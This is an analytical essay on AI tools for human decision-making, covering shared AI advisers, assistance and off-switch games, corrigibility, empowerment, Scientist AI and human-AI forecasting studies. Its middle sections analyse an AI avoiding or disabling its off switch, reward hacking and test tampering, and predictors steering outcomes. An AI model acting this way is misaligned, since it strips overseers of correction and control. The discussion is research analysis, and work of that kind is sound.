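Some writers hope that good AI advisers would help people decide whether to let AI improve itself as fast as possible. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber sets three conditions for this: people turn to AI systems for advice, the systems deserve trust because they use reliable methods, and those methods are similar enough that people can also trust each other's advisers. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, he argues, such advisers would warn everyone, and people could act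 together on the advice. He opposes training them to argue against an explosion, because nobody should trust an adviser whose answer was fixed in advance.

Goldhaber expects shared advice to change what people believe about each other. Many people might privately want to slow down but assume everyone else wants to race. If they all knew the others had heard the same warning, they might say what they thought.

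Suppose two developers each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the probability that the other developer pauses. Pausing then earns an average of 4q points, and racing earns 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, so pausing is better if q is more than one half. If each developer thought the other had a 40% chance of pausing, advisers that raised this estimate to 60% could end the race.

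If racing alone were worth 5 points, racing would be worth 4q + 1, which is always more than the 4q from pausing. Each developer would race even if it were sure the other would pause. To stop them, someone would have to detect racing and impose a penalty of more than one point. Goldhaber's advisers could still help by convincing the developers that winning would not be worth 5 points, because the winner would lose control of what it had built. Whether shared advice could prevent a race therefore depends on what the competitors think they would gain by winning.

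The computer engineer Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, starts out more pessimistic but reaches a similar idea. He had hoped that AI systems would become good enough at philosophy to guide people through the arrival of superintelligence, but now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy might be easier to teach, because its goal is clearer and systems can start with simpler kinds. A system good at strategy might realise that nobody, including itself, was ready for rapid self-improvement, and help people arrange a pause.

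Wei Dai doesn't want the AI systems to stop work on their own initiative, because a company could treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. A system that persuades people also leaves the decision to them. He warns that the plan could backfire, since being better at strategy would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over.

One commenter on his post objected that plenty of people already understand the danger but lack the power to co-ordinate the world. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on advice alone, because a government may already agree that racing is unwise but see no way to stop its rivals. Tools for negotiation and verification would address that problem more directly. Another commenter feared that companies would train their systems to play down the risks of AI. Goldhaber shares this concern, and fears that developers would advertise their systems as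 truthful whether or not they were.

### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, apply the idea of partnership to AI research itself. They argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself alone, and build AI that is good at doing research with people. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse the results together, and both would learn from the work. Developers would need benchmarks for collaboration, just as benchmarks for programming helped make models better at programming.

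Supporters of AI that helps people decide expect it to be both safer and faster than full automation. It could be safer because people would see how each new system was developed and could change course, as long as they understood the work well enough to object to it. A researcher who approves a hundred experiments a day without reading them doesn't control the process.

The claim about speed is plausible for now, since people and AI are still good at different things, but it will become less plausible if AI keeps improving. If people's share of the research takes 10% of the time and can't go any faster, then by Amdahl's formula the partnership can never work more than ten times as fast as people alone. A developer that removed people from the process could go faster and would gain an advantage over its competitors. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more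 ways. Their work is a position paper and includes no experiment that compares the two approaches.

OpenAI's language has moved somewhat in this direction. In October 2025 the company aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jakub Pachocki later described AI doing a significant fraction of the research by that date "in tandem with our own researchers". It is unclear whether they changed the goal for social reasons or because the original one looked too hard.

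### A limit that rises with human ability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

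The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. That gives developers who want more powerful AI a reason to invest in people's abilities, and tools that help people think become part of the safety policy.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average of −log p, the error that developers reduce in training. If the error averages 2.3, the perplexity is about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the average error falls to 1.8, the perplexity falls to about 6.

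Perplexity is hard to improve by cheating, provided the test uses text the model hasn't seen. But it captures only part of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a model could stay within a limit based on perplexity and still become more dangerous. Perplexity scores also let us compare models with each other, but they don't measure how far any model exceeds a person.

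The proposal leaves out much of what would make a limit effective. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is close to right as it stands, because developers can't violate a limit that hasn't been set. The proposal is more definite about what the first limit would depend on, which is mainly whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers can test this, although it is harder when models recognise that they are being tested.

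Whether the limit has any effect could also depend on how human ability is measured. Suppose people score 100 without help, and the rule lets AI score up to 50% more, or 150. With the help of such an AI, people might score 140. If the rule counts this assisted score, the limit rises to 210. An AI at that level could raise people's score again, so the limit would never stop anyone from building more capable AI. To avoid this, the rule would have to count only what people can understand and check without relying on the system it restricts. AI tools could still raise that ability, for example by teaching people or by exposing errors that they can confirm for themselves.

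### Objections to the strategy

If these tools are useful, companies may build them anyway. Elicit already sells research tools, mostly for medicine and the drug industry. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that extra investment may only replace what the market would have supplied, and that automation may later make the same work almost free. But they argue that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose to build tools with few paying customers. A charity has little to add to forecasts of share prices, because investors will pay for them. Waiting for the market is a much worse plan for a system that verifies a treaty, because it mostly benefits people who will never buy it.

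Work on applications might also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect a tool such as an automated negotiator to have a very small effect, because it might attract more investment into AI but would also draw skilled people away from core research. They concede that automating research could have larger side effects. If a project makes a protective tool available six months earlier but brings dangerous systems forward by one month, people still gain five months of protection, but they have one month less for everything else they need to do. This objection applies more strongly to co-improvement than to the other proposals, because speeding up AI research is one of its aims.

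The same tools could help people with bad intentions. A good forecasting system would be as useful for planning a coup as for preventing one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible, and that a society might commit itself permanently before it was wise enough to choose well. Forethought replies that the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, because a public with good analysis of its own is harder to deceive. It thinks the overall effect is probably positive, but says people should revisit that judgement.

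Wide access may be hard to achieve at first. If better forecasts need more compute, the richest users will get the best ones, and governments and large companies will probably get them before the public. A cheaper public version would reduce this advantage only if it were good enough to reveal what the powerful users were doing. The objection is therefore a good reason to be selective about which tools to promote. Tools that check public claims or verify agreements are safer than those that give one side a private advantage.

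Another objection is that better decisions don't align AI, since a government could fully understand the danger and still have no method for making a superintelligence safe. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include automated alignment research among their applications for this reason. Tools for judgement could also show people that an alignment method has failed before they rely on it. But these tools run on AI systems that may be misaligned, and a misaligned adviser could do more harm than no adviser. This is why Elicit's head and Goldhaber both rely on systems well short of superintelligence. Their strategy needs a period in which AI is capable enough to give good advice but not capable enough to manipulate people without their noticing, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

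Finally, it might be better to slow AI down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time at every stage, even if AI systems do most of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now advocates a verified deal between the United States and China that would start by gaining time, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that slowing down usually requires agreement among competitors, because if one developer stops, another may take its place. By contrast, anyone can build a useful tool without permission, and few people will object.

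That shows building tools is easier, but not that it is enough. Slowing down also looks less unrealistic than it did when they wrote in March 2025. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These were short, voluntary pauses by single companies, and a longer one would probably need the kind of agreement Kokotajlo wants.

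The two approaches also work well together. The 18-month negotiation would span 15 years' worth of change. Halving the pace of change would reduce that to 7.5 years' worth, and so would a tool that let the parties finish in nine months. Doing both would reduce it to less than four. A pause would give people time to build and test the tools, and tools for negotiation and verification could make a pause easier to agree on and harder to break in secret.

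## How can a machine help someone whose goals it does not know?

Any tool that helps people decide needs some idea of what they want, and people can rarely explain this fully. Someone who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight may not think to add that they won't change planes three times to save £5. A machine could treat the person's goals as unknown and try to learn them. It could also keep the person's options open whatever the goals are, or make predictions and leave the choice to the person.

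### Why a fixed objective is a poor way to help

The simplest approach is to write down an objective and build a machine that pursues it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues cite a textbook example of how this can go wrong. If a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer could subtract points for dumping dirt, but the robot might then earn more by knocking over a plant. AI agents that tamper with tests exploit the same kind of gap between the score and what the developer wanted.

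A machine that is certain of its objective also has a reason to avoid being switched off. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off.

The machine could watch what people do and work out what they are trying to achieve. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The machine shouldn't adopt the goal it finds, because a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The standard method also assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible. But someone teaching the robot would go more slowly, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

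### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model, now usually called an assistance game, that deals with both problems. It has two players, a person and a machine. The person knows what they want, written θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, choose their actions (a_H for the person, a_R for the machine), and see what the other did. Both get the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

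The machine does well only if the person does, but it can't tell exactly what that requires until it knows the person's goals, θ. The machine therefore gains by learning about θ, and the person gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person were working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If they did that here, the robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, for a total of 51, which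 is 3.16 more even though the person's own two items are worth 0.04 less.

Sometimes the best hint a person can give a machine about their goal is to do nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cook who waits because picking up an ingredient could make the robot expect the wrong recipe. Such hints work only if the machine interprets them as the person intends.

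Finding the best strategies for both players is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast methods for a repeated version of the game. Over time, these methods earn at least about 63% as much as the best fixed pair of strategies. The paper also proves that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves some games exactly, but only where a single step can settle what the machine doesn't know.

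Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the assistance game, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the game could be the core of a way to control superintelligent AI. His main argument is that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tested this idea with a simple model. A machine can take an action before a person can stop it, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

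Suppose the machine's action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to the person. Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to them is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. The machine does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, because their decision reflects information the machine lacks.

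If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is still the best choice, worth ½ × 0.8 × 10 − ½ × 0.2 × 12 = 2.8. But if the machine is 95% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 8.9, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 12 = 7.48, so the machine stops deferring. The table also includes a person who decides at random and one who never errs.

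| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 20% | −1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50% | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.9 | 0 | 7.48 |

Whether the machine defers to a person depends on how sure it is and how often the person errs. If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than acting, however sure the machine is. If the person errs 20% of the time, the machine stops deferring once it is more than about 83% sure. A machine that is 95% sure defers only to someone who errs less than about 6% of the time.

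Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly confident makes the same calculation about whether to defer as one that is rightly confident.

They also derived a general formula for the case where the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

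Δ = σ²k − |μ|c

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and k is how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action improves. If the person presses the switch at random, k is zero and deferring never helps. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

A machine that is less sure about a person's goals than its evidence warrants is less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore need the machine's uncertainty to be accurate, which is much harder than making it large.

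### When the reasons for deferring disappear

The off-switch result assumes that the machine is right about what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how much harm one wrong sign can do. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its value is either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a programming error that changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. This machine calculates the action's value as either 2 or 54, both higher than the safe alternative's, so nothing it learns about θ will make it choose that alternative or shut down.

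The faulty machine meets the harmful case 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 2 each, or 1.9 on average, so the person loses overall whatever instructions they give. The machine could have a perfectly good model of how people behave and still be wrong about what they could want, and a shutdown order can't correct that mistake.

Programmers could hard-wire the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person could then ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeyed, for an average gain of 0.9. But this protection fails if the machine finds a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey considered giving it a large reward for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when working properly. Another method is to give it a reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to get by continuing.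 Then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would make the machine avoid it.

Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong. This seems right for his example, because people need an off switch most when the other safeguards have failed. The machine would still need to have no reason to remove the module. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, and likewise aims for a machine that neither blocks its shutdown nor causes it.

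A machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns, even if its code has no errors. Suppose the same action comes up every day, and the person judges it correctly 80% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, the machine is 80% sure after one approval and 94% sure after two. If it considers only the current decision, it stops asking on the third day. In 1 case out of 17 the action is harmful, and the machine keeps doing it without giving the person another chance to object. The true odds are worse if the person's mistakes are related, since someone who misunderstood the action on Monday will probably misunderstand it on Tuesday.

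If the machine has other ways to learn what the person wants, it might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it as a further weakness of the off-switch result. The paper also describes Milli and colleagues' finding that when people make mistakes, a machine can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions literally. Requiring strict obedience would avoid some of these problems but give up that benefit.

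The original assistance game also has only one person, whose preferences never change. Real preferences do change, and a machine can influence them. If a machine has to satisfy whatever someone wants next year, talking them out of learning the piano may be easier than teaching them. Judging the machine by what they want today would remove that incentive, but would also ignore genuine changes of mind.

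People's preferences also conflict. If one person wants the room at 18 degrees and another wants it at 24, a machine with perfect information about both preferences still needs a rule for weighing one person's interests against the other's. It cannot learn which rule is fair from their behaviour.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong change loses one, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

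With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

In AssistanceZero, the algorithm Laidlaw and colleagues developed, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as game-playing programs do in chess and Go. Training required a simulated person, which the researchers built by combining planning with imitation of five real players.

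Working alone, the simulated person took 245 building actions to finish about 90% of a house. With help from AssistanceZero, the person took 179 actions to finish about 93%, and the assistant built around a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved only about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

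This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. But each house had a definite plan that didn't change, so helping someone build one is easier than helping with most decisions. The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

### How assistance differs from training on ratings

Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This can reward an answer that only looks good, such as a program with a bug that the rater misses. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the program does what the person needs, so the assistant has a reason to look for the bug.

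Developers also usually collect ratings on single answers. This discourages a system from asking a question first, even if doing so would lead to a better answer. An assistance game instead rewards the result of the whole conversation.

This method requires somebody to know the true goal during training. In Minecraft, that goal was the building plan. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, having one language model play the user, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user if the judge noticed. But it might still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the problem with ratings could return in a milder form. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their method only with imitation, because full training on ratings doesn't fit the game easily. Its advantage over ratings is therefore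 plausible but untested.

### When is a question worth asking?

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the assistance game to language models. Their method, REVOIR, has a model list possible meanings of a request and estimate how likely each one is. The model then simulates the user's answers to a question and works out how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering.

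Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday, and there is a 70% chance that they mean this week. A correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Booking at once is worth 0.7 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9 if having to answer reduces the value to the user by 0.1. But if the user can correct a wrong booking afterwards, and doing so also reduces that value by 0.1, booking at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average, so the assistant should book first. It should still ask if a mistake would be hard to undo, as when someone tells it to delete "the old files".

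In a simulated kitchen, assistants had to cook while respecting preferences they didn't know, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that its developers had trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for clarification less often when they were allowed more reasoning effort. They seemed to use the extra effort to work on their answers instead of considering whether they had understood the question.

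Language models played the users in all these tests. In the question-answering test, human reviewers agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Real users may give vaguer answers or lose patience, and REVOIR still missed over 40% of the preferences in the kitchen. Even so, REVOIR shows that a language model can use the logic of the assistance game without further training.

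### Keeping people's options open

A machine might be able to help someone without learning their goals. *AvE* (2020) proposed increasing a person's "empowerment", which it describes as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states they can reach. If a robot opens a door and doubles the number of rooms someone can enter, their empowerment rises by one bit, and the robot doesn't need to know which room they want. *AvE* found that this could help real users, although a helper that knew their goal did at least as well.

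*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to programming. Its assistant writes routine code and leaves the design to the programmer by completing code only as long as the whole completion remains predictable. Suppose it stops when the probability of the completion would fall below 50%. If each token has a 95% chance, it can write 13 tokens. But if the programmer has two equally likely designs to choose from after ten tokens, the probability falls from 60% to 30%, so the assistant stops there.

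Counting options ignores the fact that people don't value them equally. Suppose someone can reach eight rooms. Unlocking eight storerooms raises their empowerment from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 16 = 4, while repairing the bathroom door raises it only to log₂ 9, or about 3.2. Most people would rather have the bathroom. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) examines the limits of measures that ignore goals. People sometimes want fewer options, as when someone trying to quit smoking asks a friend to hide their cigarettes.

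Helping one person can leave another with fewer options, as when a robot clears one worker's path by stacking boxes in front of a colleague's door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this effect. To address it, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the power of everyone affected, now and later, into a single objective. It avoids inferring people's goals, on the grounds that goals change and behaviour can't fully reveal them. But the designer still has to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

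This approach seems most useful as a safeguard. A machine that preserved people's options would have some reason to avoid irreversible actions and leave its off switch working, even if it had misunderstood what they wanted. But the approach would do little to help people choose among those options.

### Advisers that only explain and predict

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. A patient could ask it how likely each treatment was to work and what the side effects might be. The system wouldn't need to know how she weighed a longer life against a more comfortable one, because she would make that choice herself. But any treatment has more consequences than anyone could list, so the system would still need some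 idea of what mattered to her, or she would have to ask the right questions.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and opportunities to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. One of their methods is to label the training data so that the system distinguishes facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example: if a company says its product is safe, the system would record that the company said so and assess separately whether it is true. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that such labels would also keep it from imitating the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour found in human writing.

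Accurate predictions can steer events. Suppose depositors will withdraw their money if an adviser they trust says their bank is likely to fail. If the adviser announces a 60% chance of failure, the bank fails 60% of the time, and if the adviser announces 95%, the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the usual squared-error score, where lower is better, averages 0.24 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A system trained on the results of its own announcements would therefore learn to cause the panic, even without the goal of harming the bank.

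The proposed answer is "consequence-invariant" training, in which the system gets no feedback from the effects of its predictions. Developers could train it on events that its forecasts could not influence, or ask it only what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This would remove the reward for causing a panic, but the answer might be wrong once the depositors read it. Someone deciding whether to publish the forecast would still need to know what publishing it would do.

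*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states this property as a mathematical condition and identifies a gap in it. In one example, a predictor that fully satisfied the condition could not favour a target over its mirror image, but it could still pull events towards the midpoint between them. By analogy, it couldn't favour either of two evenly matched parties, but it might push an election towards a tie. The paper requires only the training process to meet the condition, because the predictor itself can make lopsided errors and will almost certainly break the condition when training starts.

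People can also use a predictor that has no goals to build an agent that does. For example, a program could repeatedly query the predictor to find which action would make the most money, and then carry out that action.

The same arrangement could make an agent safer if the predictor checked its plans. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes installing a software update while the predictor forecasts the consequences. Suppose the predictor estimates a 2% chance that the update will take a hospital's records offline, and a 5% chance that hackers will get in if the hospital doesn't install it. Even if both figures are right, someone still has to decide which risk is worse.

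## Do people make better decisions with AI help?

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, on average, both are right on 72, both are wrong on 2, and they disagree on 26. The AI is right on 18 of those 26. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 72 + 13 = 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than copying the AI every time. To beat the AI, the person has to choose correctly in more than 18/26, or about 69%, of the disagreements. Someone who always chose correctly would get 98 right.

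Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which in this example requires a score above 90%. It depends on how well the person can tell when the AI is wrong, and on the two making different mistakes. If the person also missed every question the AI got wrong, the pair could not score above 90%.

AI help can improve a person's decisions without producing complementarity, which is when a person and AI together do better than either would alone. A hospital that isn't allowed to let AI diagnose patients on its own only needs to know whether its doctors do better with AI than without it. A company that could let AI handle customers' complaints alone also needs to know whether adding a person makes the results better or worse.

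### How good advice can make a decision worse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

improvement = value of the AI's information − cost of using it badly

The value of advice is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from it beyond what they already knew. The loss is how far the person's actual decision falls short of the ideal one. If the loss is larger than the value, useful advice makes the decision worse.

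AI help can be much more valuable than the AI's own performance suggests. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%.

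This works only if the two rely on different evidence. A doctor and an AI that look at the same X-ray may both mistake the same shadow for a tumour, and the doctor may then take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and they work out its effect when someone has to estimate a number. Let b be the strength of the background knowledge that the person and the AI share, h the strength of the person's own evidence, and a that of the AI's evidence. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who treats all the AI's evidence as new then has an average squared error of

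1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

The table uses this formula with b = h = 1 and λ = 2/3. Lower numbers are better.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | With AI, counting shared evidence twice | With AI, allowing for shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

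Someone who used the weakest AI's advice perfectly would gain 0.009, but an ordinary person loses 0.020 by double counting the shared evidence, and so would do better without the advice. With the middle AI, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. The strongest AI still helps the person, but it does better alone than the two do together. Someone who allowed for the shared evidence would do better than the AI in every row, though only barely in the last.

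Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually make the better decisions. This conclusion comes from their model, and they haven't measured how much of what AI and people know overlaps in any real job. But it fits an experiment they cite, in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. One remedy the model suggests is to train AI to notice what people miss rather than what they already know.

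### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of those without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

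The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat people by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers tested several tasks with the same design. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. If errors on the reviews were independent, and people kept any answer they shared with the AI, they chose correctly in about 60% of disagreements. They needed to do so in about 69% for the pair to match the AI alone.

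Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it means that people are worst at judging the AI's advice on the tasks where they most need help.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

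Most of these experiments used older AI that sorted images or scored cases. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Generative AI therefore doesn't seem to have brought complementarity any closer.

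Pairs did better when people and AI divided the work. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no effect. Neither result is firm, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so probably few of the studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

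### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a good test of AI help because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Two groups used assistants built on a version of GPT-4, one designed to follow the methods of the best forecasters and the other designed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. Both groups were 24 to 28% more accurate than a group that used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

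The badly designed assistant helped a surprising amount. One unusual question strongly affected the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People may have reasoned better with the assistants or copied their numbers, and the comparison doesn't show which.

AI forecasters have since become much stronger. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points a question, a margin that chance could easily explain. That is roughly the difference between giving 60.8% and 60% to an event that then happens. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 17.7 points, roughly the difference between 72% and 60%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Most of the leading systems used OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

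Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes claims that AI has caught up on another benchmark, objecting that they rely on forecasts people made in July 2024, working largely alone. This objection applies much less to the Metaculus tournament, where the professionals forecast the same live questions as the AI systems and could discuss them. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, AI systems are now better than the public but worse than the best forecasters. Most people who consult an AI system therefore have an adviser that is better at the task than they are, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

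A newer and much smaller trial suggests that users vary widely around the average. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) analysed predictions by 77 people about events that were also being traded on a betting market. They worked in teams of three, with or without one of four AI models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Ming scored the predictions by squared error on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives a score of 25.

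| Forecaster | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
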